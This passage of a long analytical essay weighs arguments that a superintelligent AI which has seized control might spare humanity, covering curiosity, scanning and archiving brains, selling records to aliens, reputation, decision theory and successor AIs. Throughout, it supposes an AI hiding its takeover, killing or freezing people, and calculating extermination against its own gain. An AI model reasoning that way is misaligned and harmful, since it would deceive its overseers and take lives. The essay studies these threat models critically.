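Musk gives the kinder example of chimpanzee reserves. People could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to protect some of them. However, people mostly protect chimpanzees because they care about them or value wild nature, and scientific interest has also put chimpanzees in laboratories. Patel added that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the chimpanzees' territory. A reserve for humans would be much better than extinction, but it would fall short of the growing human civilization that Musk hopes for.

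### Watching a wild population

A better reply to Alexander than Musk's is that a scientist can easily replace the fruit flies she kills, but human history is happening only once. The AI could simulate other histories, but none of them would be the real one. Small accidents change the course of events, so even an excellent simulation that started from today would soon diverge from what real people would have done. Interference would also contaminate the record, as in the compression argument. An AI that cared about the real history would have reason to leave everyone alive and free and to watch from a distance.

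How far this reply protects people depends on the question the AI wants to answer.

| What the AI wants to know | Best method | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| What humanity will actually do next | Watch without interfering | They live freely but without help |
| What civilizations like ours tend to do | Run many simulated or captive societies | The original population is unnecessary |
| What causes people to act as they do | Change one thing at a time and compare groups | Some live as captives, and some come to harm |
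| How human bodies and brains work | Dissect and scan | The subjects may die |

Only the first question requires the whole population to be free, and it is an unusual question for a scientist. Most science looks for general laws and uses particular cases as evidence. A field biologist may follow one troop of wild apes for decades, but usually to learn about apes in general. Observing a single population is also a poor way to find causes, because the biologist can't rerun a decade with one thing changed. Experiments allow that kind of comparison, so a scientist who wants to know how an animal works often prefers captives.

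An AI interested in general laws would therefore want to observe some people living freely and experiment on others in captivity. It could use the free population to check whether its captives behaved normally. This is a fairly good reason to spare a large free society for a time, though people taken from it for experiments would have no protection. As with calibrating simulations, the AI would need the check only until its predictions were reliable.

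Even an AI that cared only about our actual future could learn for certain what humanity will do next by killing everyone, because the answer would then be nothing. This is Alexander's empty solar system again. To rule this out, the AI would have to value the unfolding of a rich human history, and not merely knowledge of whatever history occurs. That goal is much more specific than curiosity or truth-seeking, and it already contains part of what people hoped curiosity would provide.

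Non-interference is also hard to combine with Musk's other hopes. When he launched xAI, he spoke of an age of plenty, but an AI that cured every disease and ended scarcity would change the people it was studying as much as any experiment could. A strict observer would let epidemics and famines run their course. It might step in to prevent extinction, because extinction would end the observations. It would also have to hide its takeover so that people did not start behaving like captives.

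Some people hope that an AI would preserve humanity out of respect for its own origins, even if it had nothing more to learn from us. According to the supplement, this is very unlikely, and an AI attached to its history could preserve human brains or a digital record of how our atoms were arranged, without keeping anyone alive.

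## The case for scanning and archiving humanity instead

The arguments about aliens and about curiosity both depend on people being a source of information. Supporters of the archive accept this but argue that an AI could copy the information. Once it had a good enough copy, it would no longer need the people, who take up far more land, sunlight and matter than a record does.

Turchin wants the AI to spare everyone, but his arguments may leave room for scanning and archiving people instead. He tells the AI that each person holds a lot of unique information, which uploading could preserve with few resources but which might be almost impossible to reconstruct later. He also claims to know one more reason for benevolence, which he has never published, and writes that the only way to learn it is to scan his brain, run the emulation and ask. He presumably means this as a reason to value him, but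 an AI that believed him could learn the reason from the scan without keeping him alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to simply kill people, but in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* they do not rule out that it would keep records. The most plausible story they know of in which humanity lives on after a takeover depends on those records.

### Selling the record to aliens

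In that story, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes towards every star it can reach. The probes meet distant aliens who have their own superintelligence to defend them, so the AI cannot simply take what they have. Some of the aliens buy a copy of Earth's record and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result an "alien zoo" and do not consider it a happy ending.

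Keeping the record could be worthwhile for the AI even if a sale is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storage uses resources worth 1 unit and a buyer would trade resources worth 1,000 for the record. The AI then has an expected gain whenever the chance of a sale is better than one in a thousand. It does not have to know why aliens would want humans, as long as it cannot dismiss the possibility.

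Some aliens might buy scans of humans to have a second example of a species that built an AI, and others might buy them out of pity. If humans found an AI that had wiped out its makers, they might well pay it for the makers' brain scans and give the revived people somewhere to live. Friendly aliens might do the same for us. Sceptics answer that aliens would have countless other things to care about, and that someone would have to want humans in particular enough to pay for them.

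The price could also fall quickly, because the first buyer could copy the record and sell it in competition with the AI. Buyers would also have to worry about fakes, since a superintelligence could invent a whole species, including its brain scans and literature. Living humans would not settle their doubts, because the AI could also grow humans to match an invented record.

The prospect of selling people to other agents gives the AI little reason to keep them alive. A compassionate buyer who can run a scan can revive people after the purchase, so the AI would gain little by delivering them alive. The people in the archive would have no say over who bought them, and although Turchin mentions a benevolent AI as a possible buyer, a cruel one might pay just as much.

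### Freezing first and scanning later

Turchin's advice to kill reversibly rests partly on the fact that he expects matter and computation to be easier for the AI to obtain in the remote future, so bringing people back would then take less of its resources. He also asks it to make the killing instant and painless.

A newly powerful AI might not have the equipment to scan eight billion brains, but if it were in a hurry, it could preserve everyone's brain in its first few years and leave the scanning for a later century. Preserving a brain takes much less work than scanning one. Laboratories already treat brain tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers can then slice and image the tissue over as long a period as they like. Early preservation is a problem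 for the argument, made by some people who hope the AI will spare humanity, that it would have to keep everyone alive until it could scan them, and that by then it would own so much that human atoms would hardly interest it.

The AI would have to plan ahead, though, to reach people while their brains were still intact, because brain tissue starts to decay soon after death. If it released a plague, or let its factories overheat the planet, it would end up with very few usable brains. Nobody has ever revived a frozen human brain, so the AI would also be betting on technology it had yet to invent, although that may be a reasonable bet for a superintelligence.

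### How researchers scan a brain today

An archive could hold genomes, which would let the AI grow new humans, and books, films and messages, which would show it what people said and did. None of these records would tell it everything a particular person remembers. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. They call such a model a simulation, because it reproduces a person's outputs without the processes that caused them. An emulation also reproduces the brain's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail, so it could recall the real memory or report that it has none.

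To build an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of as many neurons as they could in a living animal's brain. Then they would kill the animal, fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, and people correct its mistakes. The finished wiring diagram is called a *connectome*.

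The leading results so far come from a fly, a mouse and a human patient. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues mapped the whole brain of one adult fruit fly (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). Bae, Baptiste and colleagues recorded roughly 76,000 neurons in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain while the mouse watched video clips, then reconstructed that tissue (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, 2025). Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues reconstructed a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024).

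| Sample | Cells | Synapses | Image data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fruit fly brain | 139,255 neurons | 54.5 million between those neurons | About 80 terabytes at 10-nanometre resolution, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | More than 200,000 | About 500 million | 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex | About 57,000 | About 150 million | 1.4 petabytes |

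Other teams have since mapped the entire central nervous system of a male fly and imaged whole brains of young zebrafish, but nobody has done this for a whole mammal brain. People spent about 33 working years correcting the fly connectome, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample. Five microscopes took about six months to photograph the cubic millimetre of mouse tissue. A human brain is about 1.4 million times larger, so they would need about 700,000 years to photograph one. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites an estimate of 17 million years for the method that produced the fly connectome.

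These figures are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. It could photograph a human brain in a year with 3.5 million of the mouse project's microscopes, and it could probably design much faster ones. Human researchers have already cut costs substantially. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome of 1986 and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish.

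### How much data the archive would hold

The human sample gives a quick estimate of the data in a whole brain:

1.4 petabytes × 1.4 million ≈ 2 zettabytes

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 million petabytes. They also report that AI-based compression has shrunk such images by a factor of up to 128. If that worked on a whole brain without losing anything important, one person would need between 16 and 22 exabytes, or 16,000 to 22,000 petabytes.

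The AI might not need the images once it had traced the neurons. Nowinski calculated the storage for a bare list of the synapses in one brain:

bytes per synapse × ½ × number of neurons × synapses per neuron

Halving the total avoids counting each synapse twice, once for each of the neurons that share it. Each entry in his simplest list takes 14 bytes, enough to identify the two neurons and the terminal on each where they meet. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the list comes to about 6 petabytes. Adding each synapse's location and size raises this to about 20 petabytes. His full range runs from 0.14 to 95 petabytes because estimates of the number of neurons and synapses in a brain vary so widely.

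Turchin tells the AI that several milligrams of advanced computing material could hold exabytes, enough to preserve the information about humans. Based on this, the table assumes one exabyte per milligram, far denser than any current storage device.

| What the AI stores | One person | Eight billion people | Mass of the whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes | Under 1 gigabyte | About 6 exabytes | 6 milligrams |
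| Simplest synapse lists | 6 petabytes | 48 million exabytes | 48 kilograms |
| Compressed brain images | 16 to 22 exabytes | 125 to 175 billion exabytes | 125 to 175 tonnes |
| Raw brain images | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | 16 to 22 trillion exabytes | 16,000 to 22,000 tonnes |

A few milligrams would therefore hold everybody's genome, but one compressed brain image would take about 20. An archive of everybody's compressed brain images would weigh more than ten billion times as much as Turchin suggests. The extra weight hardly strengthens the case for keeping people alive, though, because even the raw images come to less than three grams per person. If storage turned out to be a thousand times less dense, a compressed brain image would still weigh no more than a few coins, and the whole archive would use a tiny share of the AI's resources. Running the emulations would take more resources, but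 the AI could leave them switched off.

### What a scan leaves out

The more serious objection is that the archive would lack some of what the AI wants. An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells but very little about which chemicals a synapse releases, which receptors detect them or where a neuron's ion channels are. These details help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Brains also use hundreds of other signalling chemicals, some of which change how whole circuits behave.

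It is unclear how much of this chemistry an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the fly brain that one of them, Philip Shiu, built with other researchers in 2024. It contained more than 127,000 neurons, connected according to the connectome. The modellers used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and adjusted only one number, which set the overall strength of the synapses. They left out most chemical modulation and assumed that neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, which is impressive for little more than a wiring diagram. But most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, and predicting those behaviours in a fly is much easier than reproducing a person's memories or temperament.

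Running an emulation cannot restore molecules that the scan missed, but the AI could often infer them. It could record the brain activity of a few thousand people, scan their brains, and learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning this relationship in small animals and then applying it to brains too large to record in full. Another type of microscopy, which swells the tissue and labels particular proteins, can already capture some of the chemistry directly. The AI could also grow new humans from stored genomes. They would have normal human chemistry but none of the memories of the people they replaced.

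A scan of the brain also omits the body. Hormones and signals from the gut, heart and muscles affect what a person does, so an emulation needs some kind of body and surroundings. The AI could scan bodies along with brains and simulate them together. Restarting a society would be harder. If the AI scanned people over several decades, it might have a wife as she was at thirty and her husband as he was at sixty. It could avoid this by freezing everyone at about the same time, but small errors in each emulated person might still add up to a society that behaved unlike any real one. Humans grown from genomes would have real bodies but no parents, so the first generation would learn language and customs from machines. By studying them, the AI might learn more about the effects of its own childcare than about human history.

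A scan also doesn't show how a brain changes. Synapses grow, weaken and disappear as people learn, and an emulation that got the rules of learning slightly wrong might gradually stop resembling the original. Researchers know little about these long-term changes, partly because their longest recordings cover at most about a hundredth of an animal's life. An AI could fill this gap by watching some people for decades before scanning them, which would give it a reason to delay scanning only those people.

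The archive would also leave out everything people would have done after the scan. Emulations or regrown humans could still write new music and start new wars, but their future would not be the one the living population would have had. As with curiosity, that loss would matter only to an AI that cared about the actual course of human history. An AI that wanted to predict aliens would learn about as much from any plausible human future.

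### Checking the copy before deleting the original

A more modest reply to the case for archiving is that the AI should keep people alive until it can verify their scans. Once everyone was dead, it would have nobody to check the scans against, as with simulations of history.

Emulations would be hard to verify because scanning destroys the brain, so the AI could never put a person and their emulation in the same new situation and compare what they did. It could instead record someone's behaviour for a few months, scan them, and check whether the emulation behaved the same way. It would also need to know how consistent the person's own behaviour was. Bae and colleagues had a similar problem with their mouse, so in each session they showed it the same minute of film ten times to measure how reliably its neurons responded. If an emulation differs from a person no more than the person differs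 from one day to the next, it has passed about as strict a test as anyone could set.

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still has no standard way to judge an emulation. They want tests of how an emulation behaves and how it responds when researchers deliberately disturb it, as well as how well it predicts brain activity. A superintelligence would have to develop such tests before it could trust its archive, and it would need living people to do so.

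The AI would not need to test its scans on all eight billion people. If it scanned 1,000 people and every emulation passed, it could be about 95% confident that no more than 3 scans in 1,000 would fail. At that rate, scanning everyone could still produce 24 million failed copies. The AI would lose very little data, even though the failures would be a disaster for those people.

The demand for verification is more persuasive when it concerns flaws that no test would reveal. The AI can test an archive only for the uses it has thought of, and it might later think of one that depends on something the scans missed. The option-value argument therefore has some force here. But even if nearly everyone died, the AI could guard against many unknown flaws by storing the preserved brains and rescanning them when it had better instruments, or by keeping a few hundred people alive for comparison.

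### The smallpox stocks

People have faced a similar choice with the smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, kept live virus. WHO originally planned to destroy it in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the Assembly set a new date, then repeatedly postponed the destruction to allow more research, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* The Assembly's 2002 resolution, *Smallpox eradication*, authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the virus.

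The dispute over the last smallpox samples resembles the one about archiving humans. KFF, a health policy organisation, describes a long argument between "destructionists", who think the world would be safer without the samples, and "retentionists", who want more research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Iran led the campaign for destruction in 2011. It argued that the virus might fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could now make vaccines and antiviral drugs without it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011). The United States replied that vaccine research still required the stocks. The World Health Assembly postponed the decision for three years.

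Researchers have sequenced the virus's genome from stored samples under WHO's oversight, but demand for live virus continues. WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR) still advises keeping it for research, and the Assembly endorsed this in 2024. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory again in the spring of 2026. So people have kept the virus for more than four decades, despite strong reasons to destroy it and an excellent digital record of it, because they might still learn something from the original.

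This is good evidence that a record can be a poor substitute for the original, and that "temporary" retention can last a long time when nobody can show that the research is finished. But people kept the virus only in laboratory stocks, after doing all they could to eradicate it everywhere else. The parallel for humans would be a small sample in a laboratory, or brains in a freezer, while the rest of the population died. The stocks also survived partly because the countries that held them wanted to keep them and the others could not agree on a date for destroying them, whereas a superintelligence in sole control would not need anyone's agreement.

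### Whether archived people have survived

The AI would get the same information whether or not an archived person is still alive, so their survival would not affect its decision, even though it matters more to them than anything else about the archive.

If nobody ever runs the scans, the archive is a record of the dead on almost any view. People disagree about what happens when somebody runs one. The emulation would remember the original's life up to the scan and would probably believe that it had survived. It would be right if a person continues wherever their memories and character continue, but if a person is a particular living body, the original has died and somebody new has inherited the memories. Better scanning cannot resolve this disagreement, because both sides could accept that the copy was perfect and still disagree about whether the person survived.

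*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts uploaded people as survivors only if they were willing, so two people archived in the same way could be counted differently. An earlier forum estimate of deaths from a takeover excluded people whose brains the AI froze and later revived. Under that definition, nobody could tell at the time of freezing whether the AI had killed the people it froze, because that would depend on whether it revived them, perhaps billions of years later.

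One sceptic of the sale to aliens has called such outcomes "death-flavored". A buyer might alter people's minds before running them, or several buyers might each run a copy of the same woman. The copies would lead different lives and soon become different people, and none would have a better claim than the others to be her. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares leave it to the digital humans in the alien zoo to debate whether it was technically true that everyone died.

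## The case for sparing humans to show good faith to aliens and successors

A superintelligence could archive most of what it might learn from people or sell to aliens, and then kill humanity without losing that information. But other agents might care about the killing, either for the victims' sake or because it is evidence of how the AI could later treat them. The AI would then have a reason to keep humans alive even if it had the archive.

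An AI might spare humans to protect its reputation, since other agents may treat it well or badly because of its past conduct. This differs from trade, where an agent that wants something the AI has, such as human records, may not mind how the AI got it. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) warns the AI that humans it had killed and brought back would be much less inclined to trust it. Aliens might also be able to tell whether the humans they met were survivors or later copies. Keeping a small sample alive would also be a poor substitute for sparing everyone, since an AI that kept a thousand people would still have killed the other eight billion.

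### Why aliens might care

An AI that has spread across thousands of galaxies might meet an alien power about as strong as itself. The two could agree on a border, or they could fight over the stars between them and waste much of what they were fighting for. The aliens would want to know whether the AI would respect the border if it later became the stronger side. Its treatment of humans would be evidence, because it once depended on them and then stopped needing them. If it killed them at that point, it might do the same to the aliens. Turchin compares this with judging a person's morals by how they treat pets, children or employees.

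The AI has to decide whether to spare humans before it knows what any aliens are like. They might be biological or artificial, and might care about humans a great deal or not at all. Supporters therefore extend the option-value argument to the AI's reputation and see sparing humanity as a hedge. If the AI killed its creators and later met a power that punishes such killing, that power might attack it or exclude it from agreements.

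Chakrabarti also argues that an AI that expects to share the universe with others would benefit if they all respected one another's property, and that taking everything humans own would be a poor start. However, the AI in this scenario has already seized control of Earth, so an observer with strict views on property would object whether or not people survived. Human history also suggests that powerful agents can respect each other's property while ignoring everyone else's. European empires signed treaties to divide up land whose inhabitants were too weak to stop them.

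The same doubt applies to the argument as a whole. Its supporters admit that humans might matter to alien AIs about as much as honey bees matter in human diplomacy. Governments sometimes object to how other countries treat animals, as Australia did over Japanese whaling, but they rarely refuse to work together because of it. An alien AI that had killed its own makers would have even less reason to care how our AI treated humans. It would want to know whether our AI keeps its promises, and the treatment of humans might not show this, because our AI may never have promised them anything.

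The argument still holds if only a few aliens care. If one power in a hundred refused to deal with an AI that had killed its creators, and the other 99 were indifferent, the AI would still gain something by sparing people. That gain could shrink or disappear if some powers would treat the AI worse for showing mercy. A ruthless civilization might see the surviving humans as a weakness and threaten them to pressure the AI. Such powers are probably less common than ones that object to killing, since most agents would rather have a merciful neighbour than a ruthless one, but nobody has any evidence about the proportions.

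A good reputation would also help in only some encounters. An AI far stronger than the aliens wouldn't need their trust, while a far weaker one could lose whatever the aliens wanted to take, unless their principles held them back. Reputation is most useful between rough equals, or when a stronger power is willing to leave well-behaved neighbours alone.

Some supporters suggest that humans could serve as ambassadors and show evolved aliens that the AI respects biological life. Since the AI would be a better negotiator than any human, human ambassadors would help only if the aliens cared who the ambassadors were and believed that the AI had not coached them.

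Aliens might be closer than another galaxy. Chakrabarti raises the possibility that they are already watching Earth or have picked up its radio signals. If so, they have let life here survive so far, but the AI would not know how they would feel about anyone destroying it. They might be distant relatives of ours, if life spread to Earth and other planets from a common source. The AI would have most reason to worry about such neighbours soon after the takeover, when it could not yet rule them out. Exploring nearby stars for a few million years would remove much of that uncertainty.

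### When contact might come

One estimate of how long the AI might wait to meet aliens comes from the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021). In this model, *grabby* civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. New ones can't arise in territory that another already holds.

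The model has three parameters: how often such civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and how many *hard steps* life has to complete first. A hard step is a development that is extremely unlikely in any given period, such as the first self-replicating molecules or complex cells. If life needs *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows roughly in proportion to *tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is about 64 times as likely to produce a civilization.

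Our early arrival is puzzling because many stars will shine for much longer than the Sun, so most civilizations ought to appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that evolves independently has to do so before then. They estimate that when a typical grabby civilization appears, others already control a third to a half of the universe.

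Since nobody has seen any of these regions, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, must expand very fast. We would have little warning before a fast-moving civilization arrived. If one set out towards us a billion years ago from a billion light years away, at 90% of the speed of light, we would first see it now and its ships would arrive about 110 million years later (ignoring the expansion of the universe).

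Supporters of the alien argument take the model to mean that the AI may have peers within hundreds of millions of years. An AI that values gold made in the far future as much as gold made today would not mind the delay. But it would have to look after humans the whole time, and the people it eventually showed to the aliens would be distant descendants of the ones it had spared. It would also have hundreds of millions of years to find another way to earn trust.

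The main criticism of the model is about its use of human earliness as evidence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Philosophers disagree about this assumption, so the paper also considers alternatives, including one that favours theories on which more observers exist. Humans also may not be unusually early. One participant in a forum discussion of the paper noted that human earliness is less surprising if planets around long-lived stars support less life than Earth does. In that case, the self-sampling assumption gives a weaker argument for many aliens.

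*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions a different assumption, that expanding civilizations are easy to see. Astronomers have searched for galaxies that glow with waste heat from alien industry and found no obvious cases, but such a search would miss machines that spread quietly. If quiet expansion is common, the AI could meet a rival without warning, and much sooner than the grabby aliens model suggests. It would then have good reason to take aliens seriously but very little idea when to expect them.

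### The cosmic host

Other powers might influence the AI without meeting it. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses the term *cosmic host* for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running a simulation to test the AI. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite or one of many.

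Bostrom suggests that members of the host may share norms, much as countries accept the Geneva Conventions. These norms could arise because advanced civilizations all end up with similar values, because they negotiate when they meet, or because they predict one another's choices and adjust their own without any contact. A new superintelligence would be a good *cosmic citizen* if it cooperated, respected the preferences of the host and did not push its own goals harder than the norms allowed. It could use some of its resources as it liked, but it would not decide how much its wishes counted against everyone else's. The norms might give every civilization equal weight, or more weight to older or more powerful ones.

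Nothing in this description requires an AI to spare its creators. Bostrom writes mainly for people who are deciding what kind of AI to build, and he warns them against caring only about human welfare. He even describes a case in which the host might welcome an AI that cares nothing for its makers. If attempts to align AIs usually fail and the failures all produce the same goal, a host made up of such AIs may prefer another AI with that goal.

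A gold maximiser might still have reason to show the host good faith. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, and Bostrom thinks a host may prefer newcomers whose goals are this easy to satisfy. The gold maximiser would value the two offers equally and would always want more, so other powers would have reason to be wary of it. Restraint towards humans might reassure them slightly.

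Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms whenever that is prudent, even without moral motivation. He adds that prudence can depend on uncertainty, which may not last. A young AI that can't tell whether anyone is watching might behave well, then stop once it works out that nobody is.

The cosmic host would protect humans only if its members reasoned in ways the AI could predict, coordinated across vast distances, and cared about regions they do not control. They would also need a norm against killing creators, and the AI would have to discover it. Even if each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be only about a third. A one-in-three chance could still influence an AI that feared a severe penalty, but 80% is a generous estimate for the norm because nobody has any evidence that it exists.

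### How the AI makes decisions

Whether the AI would spare humans for the sake of distant agents depends partly on its *decision theory*, the rule it uses to choose between actions when it is uncertain about their results. Supporters of the alien argument consider three such theories.

*Causal decision theory* tells an agent to choose the action that causes the best results on average. An AI that follows it would spare humans only if doing so could cause something it wants, for example by preventing retaliation. The reputation argument works for this AI if aliens can find out what happened on Earth. If aliens can't find out, or if humans stop being useful to the AI, it has no reason to spare them.

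Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. An AI that reasons this way might spare humans because doing so would be good news about how similar AIs behave, including ones it may meet later, even though it can't influence them. But killing everyone would suggest that it was a ruthless and efficient maximiser, and if ruthless AIs tend to survive, that would be good news too. Supporters of the argument for sparing humans accept that an evidential reasoner could decide either to spare them or to kill them.

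Under *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. An AI that follows this theory would expect similar AIs elsewhere to treat their creators as it treats its own. If it would rather live among AIs that show restraint, it should show restraint itself. Supporters of the good-faith argument think it is strongest for this kind of AI.

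The theories can lead to different choices in a simple case. An AI meets a weaker agent that it could safely destroy, and sparing the agent would use 1 unit of resources. The AI believes it has a 1% chance of one day being the weaker party against an AI that reasons just as it does, and that it would lose 1,000 units if that AI attacked. A functional reasoner spares the weaker agent because the expected gain of 10 units outweighs the loss of 1. A causal reasoner who thinks nobody will find out expects no gain from sparing the agent, so it attacks to avoid losing the 1 unit.

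An AI's reason to spare weaker AIs doesn't apply very well to humans. The AI wants other AIs to spare it when it is weak, and a rule that protects weaker AIs but not their creators would achieve that. Its peers could adopt the same rule, and all of them would save the resources their creators would otherwise use. Sparing humans would help only if some of those peers wanted creators to survive, or if AIs that kill their creators also tend to attack weaker AIs. Functional decision theory gives the AI a reason to cooperate with agents like itself, but humans aren't much like it.

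Turchin gives a different reason, that the AI owes its makers something. He compares it to *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a puzzle about a man stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue him only if she expects him to pay once they reach town. After he is safe, paying gains him nothing, so if the driver predicts that he will refuse, she leaves him in the desert. A functional reasoner pays, because only people who would pay get rescued. Turchin casts humans as the driver and the AI's existence as the ride. He considers the objection that somebody else would soon have built an AI anyway, and replies that it would have been a different AI with different goals.

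That reply is fair, but the comparison has another problem. The hitchhiker gets a ride only if he will pay, because the driver can predict what he will do. Developers who built an AI that took over the world evidently could not predict what it would do, so it was built without having to be the kind of agent that reciprocates.

### Sparing humans as a precedent for successors

The AI's own creations may be a greater threat to it than aliens. If it builds something smarter than itself, it faces the problem its human developers failed to solve. Turchin points out that it would face this problem again with every major improvement. He thinks a flawed successor would be worse for the AI's goals than being switched off by humans, because humans would probably correct its faults and restart it, while a flawed successor would not allow another attempt.

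Distance creates a similar risk. If the AI sends a copy of itself to the Andromeda galaxy, the original will wait 5 million years for the answer to any question it sends. The copy could develop different goals long before the original noticed.

Chakrabarti argues that an AI that spared humanity would help establish a norm that agents do not eliminate their creators unless they have overriding reasons. Each AI would then have less to fear from the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a similar rule, that you should treat your inferiors as you hope your superiors will treat you. Human rulers have sometimes reasoned this way. Claudius became Roman emperor because conspirators had murdered Caligula, but he executed the leading assassin to deter others from killing emperors. This did not work very well, and many later emperors died violently.

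A precedent would matter only to a successor that did not share the AI's goals, and that successor would follow it only if it had something to gain. Its best reason would be fear of its own successor. In a long line of AIs, each stronger than the last, every AI might follow the rule of sparing its predecessor if that predecessor spared the one before it, and destroying it otherwise. If an AI would gain 1 unit by killing its predecessor and lose 1,000 if its successor killed it in turn, it should follow the rule whenever it has more than a one in a thousand chance of losing control to a stronger successor.

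This pattern could sustain itself, but so could the opposite one. If every AI expects its successor to kill it whatever it does, none of them gains anything by sparing its predecessor. The pattern also requires that each AI expect a stronger successor. An AI that has reached the limits of technology has none to fear, so it can kill its predecessor safely. The AI before it can foresee this and has no reason to behave well either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, back to the one deciding about humans. Uncertainty about which AI will be the last might prevent this, but a superintelligence may not have many improvements left to make. Its distant copies are a more lasting worry, because they could keep drifting away from it for as long as they exist.

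The AI's treatment of humans would also set a precedent that does it little good. In this scenario the AI has taken over against humans' wishes and left them a tiny share of what they might have had. A successor that followed its example would take nearly everything from the AI and let it survive in some corner of the galaxy. But a gold maximiser wants to survive only so that it can make gold, and it could not make much there.

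Suppose the AI gives humans a millionth of its resources. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a successor will seize control and, following its example, leave it a millionth of the successor's resources. If the successor controls no more than the AI does now, the AI gives up a millionth of its resources and gets back a tenth of that on average. It would get back more than it gave up, on average, only if the successor controlled more than ten times as much. An AI that had barely left Earth might well expect that, but one that already held a large part of the universe would not.

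An AI that could align its successors would have little need to set a precedent by sparing its own makers. Turchin expects a parent AI to test its child in simulated worlds, where the child would not know who had made it. The parent would keep the child only if it was kind to whatever creators it found there, because such kindness would not depend on recognising the parent. He also argues that a parent AI that wants a cooperative child should set an example by cooperating with its own makers. But an AI that wanted to make gold could run the same tests after killing its makers. If it could choose its child's goals, it would choose making gold over general kindness.

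The precedent of sparing humans would be most useful to an AI that could influence its successors' habits but not control their goals. That AI would have safer choices, such as improving itself slowly, as Turchin advises, or building nothing stronger than itself. It might reject them if a rival was about to overtake it, but a superintelligence with sole control of Earth would have no rivals nearby.

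### Broadcasting a warning

People could also try to strengthen the AI's incentive to spare them before it takes over. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a forum post, proposes using existing radio transmitters to tell other civilizations that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. The message would advise them not to run code or build machines from Earth's instructions until they had checked who controlled the planet. It would also suggest that they treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and say that humanity would do the same for any AI they built.

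The warning might make a takeover slightly less attractive. An AI could spread fastest by transmitting a malicious program to any civilization careless enough to run it. If the recipients refused, it would have to send ships. Ships travelling to the Andromeda galaxy at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, giving any inhabitants time to prepare. The AI would also have to wait about 5 million years, the time light takes to make the round trip, before it could conclude that nobody there had heard. One supporter compares the broadcast to shouting out of an open window that someone in the room is about to kill you, when neither you nor the killer knows whether the police are outside.

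Critics doubt that anyone would benefit from the warning. A civilization without radio could not hear it, and one far ahead of us would already know about dangerous AI, so the warning would be useful for perhaps a few centuries of a civilization's history. Older civilizations might also have probes near Earth and so would not need a broadcast to learn what was happening here. Others ask whether our transmitters are powerful enough for anyone in Andromeda to pick up the signal, and whether aliens could understand an artificial language that nobody has tested even on human physicists.

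The broadcast might also do harm. It could attract hostile aliens, although the post argues that anyone able to attack us has probably already noticed the chemical signs of life in Earth's atmosphere. It could give aliens the idea of building their own AI. It might encourage our AI to expand faster, before the recipients could prepare. And if humans did build a friendly AI, aliens might distrust its messages.

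Under the reciprocity rule, humans would promise to reward other civilizations' AIs for good behaviour, but the rule is supposed to protect us after our own AI has taken over, when we could no longer keep any promises. Aliens who already objected to AIs killing their creators would not need the rule, and aliens who didn't care would have little to gain by adopting it. Some undecided aliens might adopt it, particularly if they feared their own AIs and wanted the rule to become common.

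### Writing for the AI's training data

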